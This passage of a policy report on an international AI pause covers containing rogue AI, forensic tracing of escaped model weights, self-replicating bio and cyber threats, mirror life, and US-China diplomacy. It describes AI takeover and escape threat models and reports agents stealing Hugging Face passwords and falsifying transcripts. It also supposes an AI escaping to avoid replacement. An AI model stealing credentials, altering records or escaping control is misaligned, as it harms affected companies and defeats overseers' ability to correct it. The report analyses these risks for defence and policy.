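Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would disrupt banks, hospitals and emergency services. It would also be very hard, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI might find other routes. The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are American. But other computers keep copies of those records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

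Vermeer's third option is to send other software after the rogue AI. One type would spread through the same computers and use up their processing power. Another, which he calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. He considers these tools more promising but highly speculative. A hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also be difficult to control. But its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power.

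Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably would not work, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is extremely important. His study doesn't test the coalition's main measures, because he deliberately left out local steps such as cutting power to data centres. But it does strengthen the case for having partners, since fifty governments each switching off the right data centres would do far less damage than one government trying to shut systems down worldwide.

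### Would any defence be enough?

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that even friendly AGIs could protect people from hostile ones. Attack may be easier than defence, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. People may not trust a friendly AGI enough to let it do what is necessary, and it may lack the resources to do it. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve this. That leaves extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, or building an enormous defence system.

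The argument is strongest if many groups can build AGIs, because the defenders then have to succeed every time. Suppose they have a 95 percent chance of stopping each rogue AGI. If one appears every year, they have a 60 percent chance of stopping all of them over ten years. If a pause reduces the number to one in the decade, the chance rises to 95 percent. Byrnes therefore gives a good reason to want a pause, though his doubts about global coordination also apply to the pause.

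He may be too pessimistic about the first rogue systems. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that these could be no stronger than humanity. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might try to escape despite poor chances. It might also be overconfident, or have a goal well short of taking over the world. Ordinary measures could stop such an AI, and its failed attempt would warn everyone.

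*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that stronger defences for power grids and computer networks would also help against a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Governments could therefore justify the expense even if they disagreed about rogue AGI. These defences would be most useful against early, clumsy takeover attempts. These arguments give little reason to think the defences would hold against a superintelligence, so a coalition that relied on them would still have to prevent anyone from building one.

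### An AI on servers in several countries

Suppose technicians in Singapore, Germany and Brazil find the same unfamiliar AI on rented servers. It is using stolen accounts, and when they delete one copy, another appears elsewhere. Washington suspects China, Beijing suspects an American company, and other governments suspect both.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four exercises in which American officials, former officials and researchers played the president's security advisers after a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first the players didn't know who was responsible. They saw the attack as an act of war if China was behind it, and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

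A week later in the game, the organisers told the players that it was a rogue AI, but real governments would have no organiser to tell them. The exercises also had no Chinese team, so they could show why Americans might want to cooperate but not whether China would agree.

Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting power and military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. In this case, each government could disconnect the copies on its own territory without trusting anyone. It should first preserve one copy offline as evidence. The governments should also talk over a system that doesn't depend on the public internet, because the AI might be able to read or alter their messages.

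The coalition's inspection records could then help establish where the AI came from. Inspectors would have hashes of the declared models, and if the hash of the captured weights matched one exactly, it would identify the model. Further training would change the hash, but a modified model's weights usually stay close to the original's, so the laboratories could compare the captured weights with their own inside a closed system.

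If the model came from a declared site, logs of outgoing data might show when a terabyte left. If it matched nothing on file and was too large to have been trained legally, inspectors would look for missing chip-hours. Finding none would suggest a covert project or a model that someone had kept back before the pause. A small amount of further training would be much harder to trace, because it could fall within the margin of error at one large site. If the original was a published model, inspectors could use a match to identify the company that released it years ago, but not whoever launched this copy.

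Records from different owners would be especially valuable. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords after its own investigation and had found one of OpenAI's computer addresses in its records. Neither company could have made the connection so confidently alone, and it took four days from the disclosure even though they were willing to help each other.

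An AI that escaped from a site might first have altered the site's records. Investigators would therefore have to be careful with any record it could have changed, as the falsified transcripts from July show. Power meters and network monitors outside its reach would be better evidence than its own logs.

Inspection records would not show why the AI was there. If the weights came from a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government might have released them as a weapon, the AI might have escaped, or an American spy might have stolen the weights and lost control of the AI. Investigators might eventually distinguish these explanations through interviews, informants and intercepted messages, but probably not in the first week.

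The governments could ask every member to shut down the copies of the AI on its territory while inspectors watched. This would give them some evidence sooner about whether a state had lost control of the AI or was using it as a weapon. A state that had lost control should be willing to agree, while a state using the AI as a weapon might refuse or save a copy. An innocent state might also refuse if the same servers were running a hospital, so a refusal wouldn't prove guilt. In that case, the inspectors could offer to help move the hospital's work to other machines and then ask again.

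## Self-replicating weapons

A rogue AGI would need powerful chips, so records of chip locations would help the coalition find it. Some other threats that no member controls, such as self-replicating weapons, need hardly any chips. A self-replicating weapon makes its own copies, so the harm it does doesn't depend on how much the attacker can build.

An army that wants to do twice as much damage with bombs needs about twice as many bombs. If someone instead releases a disease and each patient infects two others within five days, one case becomes more than a million in 100 days. An attacker who started with 100 cases would reach that number only about a month sooner. A small group could therefore do almost as much harm as a large state, and nobody could recall the disease before it reached the attacker's own country.

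Many biological weapons don't belong in this class. Anthrax almost never spreads from one person to another, so the number of victims depends on how much the attacker releases, as it does with poison gas.

### What exists today

Self-spreading malware is the only self-replicating weapon that attackers have used repeatedly. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through a Ukrainian company's accounting software. It paralysed the Danish shipping company Maersk and reached Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion. Victims can usually restore their systems from backups, but people may die in the meantime if the malware shuts down hospitals or power grids.

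Contagious diseases have done far more harm. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people. No one is known to have started a pandemic on purpose, but people may have started one by accident. The influenza that went around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists can now alter viruses, and they have begun to design new ones with AI. The best-known of these infect only bacteria, but the chair of the international talks on biological weapons still raised the news with delegates in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

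Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Many molecules in living things could take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and most antibiotics would not work against it. Doctors might eventually get new drugs and vaccines for people, but nobody could treat all the animals and plants at risk.

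The WHO estimates that scientists are at least a decade away from being able to make mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus estimates 10 to 30 years. How well the bacteria would survive is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they could use fewer of the nutrients found in nature than ordinary bacteria can.

Self-copying machines are the most speculative kind of self-replicating weapon. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, and some 3D printers can now make many of their own plastic parts. People still have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Robots that built more robots would come closer, but they would need mines, power and factories, which inspectors could see from the air.

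### Why counting chips would not help

A laboratory capable of dangerous work on viruses may occupy only a few rooms. Universities, hospitals and vaccine companies use the same equipment, so even an on-site inspector might not know what it was for. Someone writing malware needs only an ordinary computer. Satellite images can reveal a 10-megawatt data centre, but they would show nothing unusual in either of these cases.

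Limits on AI would leave gaps too. Published models would still run on the 16 H100s that people could keep undeclared under the MIRI draft. Specialised biology models can also be small. Training one with a billion weights on a trillion tokens of genetic data would take about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is below the draft's reporting threshold. The draft also encourages AI for drug discovery, which may use similar models.

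*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a similar gap. It ends federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. But it generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new agents, and applies only once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

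### How much AI helps a beginner

Biological weapons take practical skill as well as information. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for missing skills. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that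 normally block dangerous biology questions.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, AI might have cut a beginner's chances to a quarter or multiplied them by 2.6.

The partial results look better for AI. In the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range is 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it counts for less than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

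The models also made many mistakes, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These results are fairly reassuring about a beginner working alone in the summer of 2025, but less so about newer models or about trained biologists, who might need help with only one or two steps.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives more cause for concern, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

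Outsiders have only begun to check such assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

If AI mainly helps people who already have money and expertise, secret state weapons programmes may benefit first. An international treaty bans these programmes but has no inspectors.

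### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now 189 according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. They are supposed to report on their biological work every year, but nobody checks the reports, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

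The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. From the early 1970s, it expanded its weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox for use as a weapon while doctors elsewhere were eradicating the disease.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for more than a decade. Western governments began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

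British and American experts visited four of the institutes in 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for the research their hosts described, but they could not prove what it was for. The next year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another, beginning with civilian ones. British and American teams visited Russian institutes in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The governments then failed to agree on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Russia has still not opened its main military biological laboratories.

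An AI coalition could fail in the same way if its members opened company data centres first and left military ones for later. Each government would have revealed some of its secrets without learning about the sites that worried it most.

In 1995, negotiators also began work on a protocol to add declarations and inspections to the treaty itself, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its own defences against biological attack. This combination of objections fits Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control well.

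The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of August 2026, its delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of their report, according to CBW Events. They are further from a deal than that percentage might make it seem, because every delegation must accept the whole report, and until then none is bound by its agreement to individual parts. Russia and Iran have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification.

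The working group has one session left, from December 7 to 11, 2026, before it reports to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process might collapse without an agreement. If members agree to the draft, it would set up one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, but it would not provide inspectors. A further working group would discuss verification.

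The treaty has still been worth having. CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves, since many governments may not have wanted a weapon that could infect their own people anyway. But a coalition could build on the widespread view that such weapons are illegitimate.

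### Finding and slowing an outbreak

The coalition would probably be better at containing an outbreak than at finding every laboratory that could start one. If each patient infects two others and cases double every five days, detecting the outbreak 30 days earlier means facing one sixty-fourth as many cases. If masks, ventilation and isolation then prevent 60 percent of infections, each patient infects only 0.8 others on average, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases would die out after about 4,000 more.

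Defences such as masks and early warning work even if nobody knows who made the disease. They also avoid much of the prisoner's dilemma, because a country is better off with them whatever its rivals do.

Coalition members could begin with the companies that make DNA to order. Many already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse those for known pathogens. But most countries don't require this screening, so a customer refused by one company can try another. A coalition that included the United States and China could make screening compulsory for most large suppliers. It would also have to keep improving the screening software, because a list of known pathogens may not catch a new one. Hendrycks and colleagues use DNA screening as a model for AI companies, which could detect and refuse dangerous requests.

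Next, members would share disease surveillance. Hospitals could test unusual infections and cities could test their sewage, then send the results to all members. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which followed a crisis exercise about a virus, proposed better biological surveillance and early warning for the United States. An international system would be more useful, but it would depend on governments reporting outbreaks quickly. More than six years after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, scientists still disagree about its origin, partly because China has not shared all the early data. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the coalition might need its own reporting channel.

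Investigating an outbreak can also reveal a weapons programme that inspectors missed. In 1992 American scientists led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited Sverdlovsk. They and their Russian colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site on the day of the leak, which ruled out the story about contaminated meat. If a joint team had been able to go in 1979, the world might have learned of the Soviet programme ten years earlier.

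The United Nations Secretary-General can already investigate alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons, under rules from 1989. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that in October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of those rules (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). The rules may well need updating, but governments could also use a review to weaken the investigators.

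A trusted team could also clear innocent countries. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of breaking the biological weapons treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documentary evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If such accusations go unexamined for long enough, governments may start to ignore true ones.

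Protective equipment is the simplest of these defences. If a reusable respirator costs $30, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, about 1 percent of the cost of replacing 4 million H100s with inadequate security features. Members could stockpile respirators without revealing any secrets. Vaccines are more politically sensitive, because a country that secretly vaccinated its population against a rare disease might seem to be preparing an attack. Sharing the vaccine would make that suspicion less likely.

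### Banning mirror life before anyone makes it

The coalition could also agree not to create certain organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, warned that mirror bacteria could cause catastrophic harm. They argued that nobody should make such bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than they believed. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined their analysis and supported its main findings.

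International bodies have since taken up the warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. According to the United Nations University, the board's brief suggests a dedicated global forum to define "red lines".

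None of this is a binding ban. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful purpose, but a company could say it wanted mirror bacteria for manufacturing medicines. The new US policy denies federal money to anyone creating a mirror organism, but the government acknowledges that Congress would have to act to stop all such research, including privately funded work.

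*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long. It treats medical countermeasures as a limited fallback, which seems right, since a vaccine for people would not save crops or forests.

Negotiators would have to distinguish mirror organisms from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs. The UK government's *Mirror life* summarises an expert discussion that stressed this distinction. Chemists can make the molecules without bacteria, so a ban on the organisms would do little harm to medicine. It would probably also be easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous viruses, because creating mirror organisms would take large investments and major technical advances. A secret project would need rare specialists for many years.

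Mirror life is a much easier case than frontier AI because nobody is close to making it, no company depends on it for revenue, and many of the scientists best placed to build it want a ban. If the United States and China could not agree to ban mirror life, they would be unlikely to agree on an AI pause.

### Would an AI pause help?

A pause would prevent new models from giving attackers better advice. It would also slow the spread of dangerous advice to models that anyone can download, which have often matched the best closed models within about a year. A company can block dangerous questions to its closed model and watch for suspicious users, but it loses this control when it publishes a model's weights.

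Existing models could still provide help during a pause. If the pause began in late 2026, they would include systems such as Mythos 5, which are much more capable than the ones in the laboratory trial. People might also learn to use these models better.

But a pause could also slow the development of vaccines, treatments and tests. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, note that AI could advance medicine even as it makes misuse more likely. Infectious disease experts have raised a similar objection to the American limits on virus research. They worry that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

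However, other parts of defence often take longer than research. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. A better AI might have found a better design, but it could not have made volunteers' immune systems respond faster. Attackers also face physical obstacles, as the laboratory trial showed, but a good AI tutor might help them with the skills they lack.

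A pause would probably do more to hold back biological attackers than defenders, especially if small medical models remained legal. The advantage would be much greater if governments used the time to stockpile respirators, build vaccine factories and require DNA screening. They could do all of this without a pause, but they would have to do it before the next models arrived.

The case for a pause is weaker for malware. The same AI can find a flaw for a criminal or for the software company, which can send out a repair within hours. But many users are slow to install repairs. Microsoft fixed the main flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but two months later the worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A pause would give such users time to catch up, though it would deny defenders better tools against criminals who already have a capable model. The coalition could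 reduce this disadvantage by giving trusted security teams early access to the strongest approved models, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

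## Whether states would join, stay and agree on an end

Inspections, penalties and shared defences all depend on states joining the pause, above all the United States and China. The first premise of the pause is that each of them would be better off with joint restraint than with a race. Neither government had accepted that premise by late 2026.

### Washington, Beijing and the companies

President Donald Trump said at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Two months earlier he had dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued at the time that rushing safety rules into law would make the United States lose the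 race to China.

The US government can stop a company when it wants to. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and it said rival systems had the same weakness.

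President Xi Jinping sounds more worried than Trump. He warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control", and in Shenzhen he called on the United States and China to coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But his government also rejects a slowdown. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

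American companies have given Beijing some grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic called in June 2026 for the option of a verified pause, and in September its head, Amodei, proposed pacing frontier AI development. But Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. From Beijing's point of view, his plan would let democracies slow down once China could no longer catch up.

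Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that proposing a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She would start by sharing advice on cybersecurity and keeping AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggests that each country reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. These steps are easier to agree on because neither government would have to give up its place in the AI race, but they would not end the race.

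### Why the leader and the follower want different dates

Under a pause, the United States would give up its chance of winning the AI race outright. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI chips, and their investors have paid for growth that a pause would prevent. In return, the United States would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and keep China from overtaking it. China would give up its chance to catch up and would have to open its laboratories to its main rival. But it would be safer from an American superintelligence, and that safety should matter most to the side that expects to lose the race.

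A pause suits the leading country when its lead is shrinking, because the pause preserves the remaining lead, and it suits the follower when the lead is growing, because the follower would otherwise fall further behind. If both governments see the same trend, one of them will usually want to delay the pause.

Something similar happened with nuclear tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, just after it had finished a large series of tests and just before the United States began one. The United States went ahead with its series, and then both countries and Britain stopped testing from November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. The halt lasted almost three years.

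The United States and China could both gain from a pause if it makes catastrophe less likely than a race would. Suppose control over future AI is worth 100 points in total, and a catastrophe leaves nothing for anyone. A race with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is then worth 80 points on average, and a pause that cuts that chance to 5 percent is worth 95. If both governments think the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, the United States expects 56 points from racing and China expects 24. They could divide the 95 points from a pause so that each gets more than it expects from racing.

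Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and China thinks it has a 40 percent chance. They would expect 64 and 32 points from a race, or 96 in total, so no division of 95 points could satisfy both. If they also came to believe that a race had a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, they would expect only 48 and 24 points, and a deal would again be possible.

The current situation may be closer to the one where they can't agree. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If so, evidence that a race is dangerous would help more than evidence about who is winning, unless the latter persuaded the overconfident side.

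The division also has to hold after the pause ends. The United States could promise China an equal say over superintelligence, but if it still had seven times as many chips when the pause ended, China would have little reason to believe the promise. China might therefore ask for chips at the start. But the United States tightened its export rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in third countries, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

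### A dialogue and a hotline

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent held a first dialogue on it during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the name in the Chinese text is the AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

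The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

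Officials had scheduled the formal US-China dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

The details of the incident channel are also unsettled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under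 that higher threshold, Washington might have said nothing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although an early warning would have been useful.

A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI talks could also stop for unrelated reasons, as nuclear arms control talks did in 2024, when China suspended them because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan. The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

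McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. A working channel would still be valuable in a false alarm or if a rogue AGI escaped. But using it would not require either government to limit its own AI, so agreement on a channel is weak evidence that the two would agree on a pause.

### Could there be a treaty?

Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to approve it. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block a treaty. Harris and his brother Edouard interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that there will be no AI treaty between the United States and China if things continue as they are. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

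A US president can make some international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years, and Congress approved the deal by a simple majority in each house. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal took effect without Congress approving it. A pause might still need Congress, because a 1961 American law requires a treaty or legislation for agreements that limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could disagree about whether an AI data centre counts as an armament under that law.

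An agreement that a president makes without Senate approval is easier for the next president to abandon, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Senate approval is not much protection. Presidents also withdrew from two treaties the Senate had approved, leaving the one that limited missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. A ten-year pause that began in 2027 would have to survive three presidential elections. If each had an 80 percent chance of leaving it in place, the pause would have about an even chance of lasting.

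The Harris brothers expect a deadly accident to change the politics, such as a rogue AI cutting off electricity to 93 million people for a month and killing two million. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests above ground. The Senate later approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

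That treaty let both countries keep testing underground, where explosions were harder for outsiders to detect, and the arms race went on. A shock may create the will for an agreement, but governments can use only the inspection methods that are ready by then. If most of those methods need years of work, leaders who wait for a disaster may get a halt they can't verify. A disaster might also divide governments. If investigators traced the blackout to a Chinese laboratory, many Americans would want revenge before negotiations.

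Amir thinks enforcement is a more basic problem than votes or timing. He considers nuclear arms control a good model for rules about AI but a poor one for enforcing them. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and visible factories, whereas the data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people behind AI are spread across the world economy. He points out that within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese company SMIC was making fairly advanced processors for a Huawei phone.

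This shows that a government can get around restrictions a rival imposes on it. It is weaker evidence about restrictions that the government has accepted and that also bind its rival. SMIC's processors were also about five years behind TSMC's best. Amir gives too little weight to how few companies can make frontier chips, though his argument would be stronger if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on ordinary chips.

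He recommends limits instead of a pause, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force, and thinks they would benefit each country whatever its rival did. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents. An army that waits for a human decision could lose to one that doesn't, so requiring human authorisation also depends on trust or verification.

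### States outside the coalition

France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing. When the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961, it cited the French tests as one reason. A state outside an AI pause can likewise harm it by advancing its own AI or by giving a member an excuse to leave.

Many governments could afford to train a large AI model outside the pause. A hundred thousand H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices and could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in eight months. A state outside the pause would also attract researchers whose work the members had banned. It would enjoy much of the pause's safety without accepting its limits, so it might stay out even if it thought the pause was a good idea.

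The coalition's best defence is its control over chips. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were all members, an outsider could buy few new chips and would have to rely on those it already owned, which would gradually wear out. About a fifth of the world's stock belongs neither to the five largest American owners nor to China, so the coalition would need to persuade the states that host those chips to join before it cut off their supply.

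The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members and gave poorer members extra time and money to replace them. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But companies soon found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and frontier AI has no known substitute.

The coalition could offer governments generous access to existing models, either by selling AI services at cost or by supplying inference-only chips once factories made them. A government with such chips on its own soil would depend less on the coalition's goodwill than one renting a service that the coalition could cut off. But each shipment would give inspectors more sites to watch.

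These offers would need American support. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad and suggested that exporting advanced chips had been destructive. He admitted that he hadn't yet discussed the ban with his advisers. If he imposed it, the coalition would lose one of its main inducements, and the United States could not build the data centres within China's reach that Plan A requires.

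Some states would want protection more than AI. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to end its secret pursuit of a nuclear weapon by calling into question their alliance and the financing of South Korea's reactors. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Security promises may be less persuasive now. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

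Other governments may not want to wait for the two powers. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to agree on a safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person involved described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval.

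Amir thinks such middle powers can draft rules but can't enforce a pause. A small group of them could still slow both superpowers down, because frontier AI depends on Dutch machines, German mirrors, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and the European suppliers rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be unlikely to use this power against its wishes.

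### An unaccountable power

A coalition strong enough to enforce a pause could also abuse its strength. Under the MIRI draft, the two founders could rewrite the rules for everyone, and members could bomb a data centre in a country that had never joined. If India were about to overtake China in chip-making, China would have a motive to declare India's factories unsafe, and the United States might go along in return for a favour.

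Weaker states have seen temporary arrangements between unequal members become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was first agreed for 25 years, and its five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons gave up their chance to let it lapse, and thousands of warheads remain.

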